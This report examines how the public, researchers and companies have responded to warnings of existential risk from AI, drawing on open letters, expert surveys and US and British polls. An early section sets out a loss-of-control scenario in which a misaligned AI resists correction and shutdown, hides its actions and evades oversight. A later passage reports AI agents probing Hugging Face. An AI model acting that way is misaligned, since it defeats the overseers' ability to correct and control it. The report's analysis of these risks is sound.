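# How industry and the public respond to expert warnings of existential risk from AI

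## What experts have warned of, and what counts as a response

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. Researchers have discussed the possibility since the early decades of computing, mostly among themselves. In 2023, several of the field's most senior scientists and the heads of companies that build the most advanced systems began signing public warnings about it. The public, company staff, executives, investors and governments have all since heard some version of those warnings. It is harder to establish whether any of them acted differently as a result, and the answer depends first on what the warnings asked for and what counts as a response.

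The warnings are mostly about two routes to catastrophe, which Axios set out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): someone misuses a very powerful system, or everyone loses control of one. In the first case, which is easier to picture, a group that wants to kill large numbers of people might use an AI system to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure, and the system would do what its users want.

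Experts also warn that people could lose control of AI. In this scenario, developers train a system toward an objective that differs from the one they intended. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". People can notice and correct the error in a weak system, but a far more capable one might prevent the correction. Almost any objective is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so resisting shutdown would usually be useful to it. Safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that do the same in turn, could leave people less time to notice the error. To escape control, a system would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. According to Axios, the 2026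 International AI Safety Report concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

The two routes overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that an AI system that helps to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The distinction still matters for judging responses. A company can reduce misuse by restricting who may use a model, but this does not help if the company itself cannot control the model. It would then need to develop better methods of control or decide not to build the model.

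### What the collective warnings asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, makes the most concrete demand. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, so that any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to halt all AI research or stop using products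 already on the market.

More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The count eventually reached 31,810. A signature does not necessarily show worry about extinction, since the letter also raises concerns about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs.

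Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wrote in *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the text short so they could see how many of their colleagues shared that concern.

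The statement attracted prominent signatories. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three ran frontier companies, those training models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern machine learning, also signed, as did Bengio, Russell, professors from Chinese universities and executives of Microsoft and Google. Leaders of Meta had not signed.

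On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had with the pause letter by releasing its Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It is the press release, which the Institute republished in March 2026.

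Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed the open letter, as did many people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and Meghan, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, but the press release lists no chief executive of a frontier company. The number of signatures later passed 134,000.

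The calls to stop, prioritise and prohibit differ greatly in what they demand and how easily anyone can check whether they have been met. Anyone could have checked in the autumn of 2023 whether laboratories had stopped training larger models for six months. The May sentence does not specify who should do what, so a chief executive can sign it and go on building. The October prohibition has no end date, but it covers a kind of system that nobody had built, so a company could release stronger models for years without clearly breaching it. Supporters differ on how much it demands. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

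### How far AI researchers agree

Signatures show that some experts worry. Surveys give a better idea of how many, though a lot turns on the question.

The most widely reported figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent work in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but answers varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Across several wordings of the question, the medians were 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

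Grace and colleagues also found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Respondents were more divided on the pace of progress. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey by Grace and colleagues after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them assume the outlook of people who already fear extinction. The survey's results give this objection some support. When asked to divide 100% among five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, respondents gave the extremely bad outcome 9% on average. When asked about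 extinction or disempowerment alone, they gave it 16% on average. The median was 5% both times, so the wording seems to affect the high answers much more than the typical one.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did not ask for probabilities. The survey, which Nature covered in April 2026, gathered 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers in June and July 2024. One open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of the answers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The share rises to about a tenth at most if it includes the answers that the team classified under alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment.

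O'Donovan and colleagues regard this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in media and policy. Their survey measured researchers' priorities, so it does not contradict the 5% median from Grace and colleagues, who measured beliefs. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Both surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed theirs.

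For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have held both views. The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster regard AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that its users can always switch off. People in the other expect sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

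The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that warnings would be more effective if they began by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, but the survey cannot show it, because people who already worry have a reason to learn the terms, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

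More recent expert estimates are high, but for outcomes that can fall far short of extinction. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if organisations and governments carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% among AI experts.

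Individuals' estimates, nicknamed p(doom), vary even more widely. Axios lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton says 10% to 20% but calls any such number a wild guess.

### The sceptics' case

The strongest objection to the loss-of-control story concerns recursive self-improvement. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI systems have produced many correct proofs of hard mathematical results but denies that this brings a runaway process any closer. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some that help to train its own underlying language model. In both cases, AI improves part of a system under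 human direction. Klainerman, a mathematician, compares this with laboratory work on the origin of life. Chemists have made many of a cell's components over seventy years without assembling a living cell, partly because reactions that work in isolation can fail when combined. Present systems also improve against objectives that people supply, and nobody can say what objective would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. People who predict an intelligence explosion therefore need to explain how one would sustain itself.

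That argument is a good reason to distrust confident dates for superintelligence, but Klainerman concludes more from it than it supports. Misuse does not require self-improvement. A system would not have to invent new physics to escape control, since long-term planning and concealment are much more ordinary abilities. Progress that still needs some human help might also be too fast for oversight to keep up. The argument makes the fastest scenario less likely but leaves the probability of slower ones roughly unchanged.

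Other critics focus less on whether the risk is real than on the effects of talking about it. Nature argued in a 2023 editorial that the image of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. *Nature and the machines*, a reply, faults the journal for ignoring the cost of being wrong. A commentary from the think tank Brookings takes a middle position, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms but also need to understand the existential threat. People can test the editorial's claim now, unlike forecasts of extinction, by looking for signs that warnings have attracted investment and held back regulation since 2023.

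### Six levels of response

A "response" to a warning can be anything from reading a headline to cancelling a training run. It helps to separate six levels.

1. Attention: people notice the warning. Page views and news coverage are the usual evidence.
2. Belief: people think the risk is real, or give it some probability.
3. Priority: people give the risk weight against their other concerns. Pollsters call this salience.
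4. Stated position: a person or organisation declares in public what should happen, or what it intends to do. A company's safety framework, its published policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards, belongs here as long as the company alone can rewrite it.
5. Binding rule: a law or other obligation that someone else can enforce.
6. Changed conduct: someone does what they would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model, leaving a job or refusing to insure a company.

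Changed conduct is the hardest response to establish, because it requires judging what would have happened without the warning. For example, a company might delay a model because of a warning or because it is short of chips.

One level of response does not necessarily lead to the next, and people can agree with a warning without being very worried themselves. In June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults about it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement, but that 68% worried only a little, or not at all, about negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

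### Main warnings, 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: signatories of the pause letter ask for a six-month stop to training beyond GPT-4.
- 30 May 2023: scientists and company heads rank extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 25 October 2023: the campaign group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute call for US policies on present and emerging harms, under the heading of AI licensing.
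- 14 February 2024: The Elders, a group of former world leaders, join the Institute in urging governments to address existential threats, including ungoverned AI.
- September 2025: Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns in an interview on Michigan Public (2025) that time is running out.
- 22 October 2025: signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence call for a conditional prohibition.
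- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the case for a globally coordinated halt.
- March 2026: a coalition issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration against AI that replaces people and concentrates power.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that draws over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
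- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development of frontier models, as Klainerman recounts.

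## What the public believes and how much priority it gives the risk

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. The share who believe in the danger depends heavily on the question. In the United States and Britain, it has ranged from 9% when pollsters asked whether extinction was likely within ten years to 75% when they asked only whether a threat to humanity was a concern.

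### The main polls of 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults, on behalf of Politico, how great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. Together these groups make up 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

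Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found even more concern. Some 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of adults must therefore have been both concerned and distrustful, so doubts about the companies do not stop people from taking the danger seriously. 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

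The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. People can answer "too fast" for many reasons. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* but said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own.

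The most useful poll on priority is from The Argument, an online magazine, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues.

### Why estimates of belief differ so much

The difference between 27% in June and 63% in September is more likely to come from the questions' wording than from a change in opinion. In the spring of 2023, two pollsters got results about as far apart within a few weeks of each other.

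YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a time limit, and 44% answered "very likely" (17%) or "somewhat likely" (27%). Rethink Priorities (2023) then polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, partly to check those results, and set time limits. It estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. Rethink Priorities suggested that some of YouGov's respondents had the very distant future in mind, but the two polls also offered different answer options, which may explain part of the gap.

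Polls get their highest figures when they ask whether people are concerned. In December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac's American figure from September 2026 is almost the same, so it is hard to attribute the high concern in that poll to the September warnings.

| Pollster and date | Question, in short | Share agreeing |
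|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, in Jain, US, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, in Rethink Priorities, US, spring 2023 | Extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, no time limit | 44% |
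| Politico, in The Express Tribune, US, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, US, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 75% |

Some of these questions are easier to agree with than others. Strictly, someone who calls extinction "likely" should give it about even odds or better. "Moderate risk" is easier to agree with, since people judge a risk by its stakes as well as its probability. Most passengers would call a 5% chance of a plane crash a serious risk, but they wouldn't call the crash likely. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is easier still, because disagreeing with it means ruling the possibility out.

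"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person who is concerned about AI ending the human race may think it is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. People also report less concern when they have other feelings to choose from. In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 US adults tick any number of feelings about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

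Asking for a number avoids some of these problems and creates another. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. All four figures describe the same population. An invented group of 100 people shows how they fit together:

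| Probability of extinction | People giving that answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 12 |
| 15% | 10 |
| 30% | 18 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 90% | 12 |

To find the median, line the people up from the lowest answer to the highest. The first 45 say 5% or less, and the next ten say 15%, so the people in the middle (the 50th and 51st) both say 15%. To find the mean, add up all the answers and divide by 100:

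(13 × 0 + 20 × 1 + 12 × 5 + 10 × 15 + 18 × 30 + 15 × 50 + 12 × 90) ÷ 100 = 2,600 ÷ 100 = 26%

The 12 people who say 90% account for almost 11 of the 26 percentage points in the mean. If they said 50% instead, the mean would fall to about 21% and the median would stay at 15%. A headline saying that the average American sees a 26% chance of extinction would therefore be misleading, since more than half of this group gives a much lower figure.

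The same group also shows how a choice of words can produce very different headlines. Of the 100 people, 27 give extinction at least even odds, 55 give it at least 15%, and 87 give it some chance above zero. A pollster who asked them whether extinction was likely, whether it was at least a moderate risk and whether it was possible might report 27%, 55% and 87%, though nobody had changed their mind. (The match with The Argument's 27% is a coincidence.)

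Answers about what to do depend just as much on how the question is asked. When Public First offered two positions, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the possible benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Evidently, many people who choose a pause over continuing prefer a milder option when one is offered.

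The polling firm Data for Progress got a much higher figure by describing a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The firm released these results the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of its polling beforehand. Support for a pause was 20 points higher in this poll, from before the main September warnings, than in Politico's poll from after them. Because the two polls asked different questions, the gap is not good evidence of a trend or that the warnings put people off.

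### Before and after the September warnings

Comparing opinion before and after requires asking the same question both times, and such data are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single point in time.

It also needs a change too large to be chance. Public First and, in May 2026, CBS News each questioned 2,064 adults, but Public First gave its margin of error as 2.2 points and CBS News as 2.7. The textbook formula for a purely random sample gives the smaller margin. The larger one presumably allows for weighting, the adjustment that makes a sample match the population. A comparison between two polls is subject to the errors of both, so if each has a margin of about 2.8 points, their results have to differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Smaller polls have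 to differ by more.

The clearest comparison shows no change in opinion. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. At the end of September, after Coxon's resignation and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, the figures were 53% and 34%. The two-point fall is well within sampling error.

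YouGov, by contrast, reported rising concern about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers its survey for The Economist of 18 to 21 September, and a British article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, followed a week of warnings. These findings can be reconciled with Quinnipiac's, because a person who has just become more afraid of extinction has no particular reason to think worse of the chatbot that helps with their emails. The September warnings probably did little to change people's general view of AI in daily life. They may have raised fear of the worst outcomes, but a poll would have to ask the same question about extinction before and after the warnings to measure by how much.

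Even a clear rise in public worry would be hard to attribute to the warnings alone. In the same weeks, Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call, President Trump dismissed fears of extinction, and reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, two months before a major hack. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm campaigns. People who grew more worried may have been reacting to what AI systems had done, or to the effect of data centres on their electricity bills.

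Surveys from the first wave of warnings show a small rise in worry about AI. Rethink Priorities asked about worry in April 2023 and again on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The share of adults who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities put the chance that a randomly chosen June respondent worried more than a randomly chosen April respondent at 52%, where 50% would mean no change.

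In Britain, YouGov found a bigger change on a different question. After the Center's statement, the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival was 10 points higher than a year earlier. But ChatGPT had come out during that year, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the statement. AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%), and people were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime.

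Larger changes happened before September 2026. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain either rise. The changes are also hard to explain as a simple response to warnings, since on Gallup's measure the public became less worried about AI in the two years after the first warnings, and by 2026 worry had only returned to about its 2023 level.

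The largest shift has been among liberals. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity, by 45% to 42%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* later reported 44% for conservatives and 61% for liberals. Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among liberals, since it would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points even if each survey had included only 300 of them. The Politico poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 seeing at least a moderate risk of destruction, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

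This partisan sorting had begun before Coxon resigned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed. President Trump may well have driven this split, since he has made AI development a national priority and partisans often take their view of a new issue from their leaders. Expert warnings could have produced the same pattern only if they had reached Democrats and missed Republicans. Still, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

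Britons and Americans give similar answers to the few comparable survey questions. *UK Compass*, a survey of British attitudes, found that 65% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, against 64% in the American AP-NORC poll. Only 2% of Britons thought it was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of Americans. This similarity is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to warnings drives opinion. Most of the companies and the people quitting them are American, so one might expect a wider gap if it did, but the two publics share a language and much of their news.

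### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were barely more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. Overall, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought it likely but did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4% of voters ranked AI in their top two without calling extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Given rounding, the two rates could be almost equal.

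A top-two list can understate concern, because an issue can matter a great deal to someone and still come third. Without a ranking, though, almost everything looks important. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents could agree with all of this without giving anything up. Politicians usually have to choose what to spend time on, so The Argument's 6% is a better guide to the pressure they feel.

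The gap existed by April 2023, weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities asked Americans that month to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI, the lowest share of the five specific causes it listed.

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain the gap by arguing that people see a worrying possibility, but one that stays theoretical until it affects their own lives. Their best evidence is that voters opposed a ban on automation in every industry they were asked about except software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares the issue with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

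Other polls also make distance a good explanation. In 2023, more than half of the Americans who thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it was that likely within ten. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned about their own. Most people expect even job losses to happen to others. Engagious (2026), which tested messages about AI in August, found that catastrophic risks became plausible to respondents only after they heard a real example of harm, the Hugging Face incident, though this test concerned belief and not priority.

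People may also feel that they can do nothing about AI. The truck driver in the AP-NORC poll said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". CBS News (2026) found in May that 67% of adults doubted that the government would make sure AI was used appropriately, and about 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that people may dwell more on harms such as job loss because they can at least plan for them. These results are consistent with the helplessness explanation but don't test it. A test would need to establish whether the people who feel powerless are the ones who leave AI off their lists, which can't be determined from national totals. People also distrust the government on issues other than AI.

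The public probably cares more about immediate harms from AI than about existential risk. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and the most common fears were job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency, or relying on AI to do one's thinking (56%). In Britain, the national statistics office, ONS (2026), found that people's main complaints were that AI makes it hard to tell whether news is fake (81%), uses personal data without consent (77%) and makes cybercrime more likely (63%). Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that Americans' everyday worry about AI correlated much more strongly with expecting net harm from it than with expecting extinction.

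Data centres show how public opinion responds when a concern affects household bills. Fortune (2026) reports that three separate opinion trackers found views of data centres shifting in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

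However, fear of job losses or fake news can only explain why extinction is not people's main worry *about AI*. A voter who fears losing their job to AI could still name AI as an important issue, so competition from other issues better explains why AI as a whole ranks so low. When the ONS asked British adults in June 2026 about the important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service and 70% the economy. Some of the concern about the economy is presumably about AI.

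Many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may not believe it in a way that affects what they do. Giving that answer has no consequences for them, and Rethink Priorities itself warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may collect "pseudo-opinions". If many people work out an answer on the spot, one would expect both the large wording effects and the weak link between belief and priority in The Argument's poll.

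This explanation is incomplete, because people's answers about extinction predict their other answers. In the April 2023 survey, people who gave extinction a higher chance within 50 years were more likely to support a pause on some AI research and to worry about AI day to day. Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were adjusting their answers to look sensible or well informed, by asking them to guess how many other Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who held that view themselves. If people were exaggerating their fears to please the pollster, one would expect the guess to be below 9%. The difference is small and could have other causes, such as people misjudging their neighbours, but it does not support the idea that respondents inflate their fears.

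The best-supported explanations for the low priority are therefore that the risk seems distant and that other issues compete with it. The very high figures, especially those from questions about concern, are probably partly due to survey answers committing respondents to nothing. If these explanations are right, a visible disaster would raise the priority of AI much faster than another open letter. Asked what would make voters care, Yank-Jacobs worried that the answer was "a crisis".

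### People keep using AI, and few campaign against it

Concern about AI has not kept people from using it. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. The polls on education show that opinion of AI worsened over almost the same period. Even among people who used AI every day, Rutgers found in August 2026 that 48% were worried about it. A science teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that she regularly used AI to create assignments but was deeply concerned about its effects on children.

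The British figures are similar. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. It found that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies and 41% were afraid of AI, but 43% expected to use it in future and only 26% did not. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 34% of British adults used AI frequently and 37% never did. YouGov's later article *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week.

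People who keep using chatbots may still be afraid of them. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful without changing the chance of extinction. People who worry about climate change still drive to work for the same reason. Companies can see from continued use that public fear is not driving customers away, and a boycott would need far more people to act together than any poll suggests are ready to.

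Petitions are a fairer test, since signing one takes a minute and the signer gives up nothing. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 pause letter. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 30% of US adults, or roughly 80 million people, said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Even if everyone who signed the 2025 statement were American, there would be only one signer for every 600 people who hold that view. Many of those people have surely never heard of the statement, so the small number of signatures is better evidence of how little anyone has organised them than of how sincere they are.

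## How wording and messenger change the public's response

Warnings of extinction make people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and there is little sign that they make people care less about the harms AI already does. But messages about jobs or children are better at making people want to act. Researchers have hardly studied whether it matters who gives the warning.

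### What an experiment adds to a poll

A poll can show that people who have heard a warning are more worried than people who haven't, but not that the warning worried them. People who already worry about AI may read more about it and so come across more warnings. A survey experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who sees what. Researchers split respondents into groups at random, show each group a different message or none, and ask everyone the same questions. With enough people, the groups will be nearly identical on average in their politics, news habits and existing worries. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the message must be the cause:

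effect of the warning = average answer of the group that saw it − average answer of the group that saw nothing

Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group saw five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the groups' responses.

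The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A quarter of a point is equivalent to one person in four raising their rating by one point while everyone else's stays the same. The effect is small, but people saw only five headlines. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasts, or how hearing such warnings and the replies to them for years affects people.

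Researchers can also randomise policies instead of messages. In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. The link with perceived risk is only a correlation, because the study randomised the proposals and not people's perceptions. It does not establish that warnings would increase demand for safety rules by making AI seem riskier.

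### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

A longer and more direct warning seems to move some people further, but the best-known test of this has a much weaker design. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

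*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

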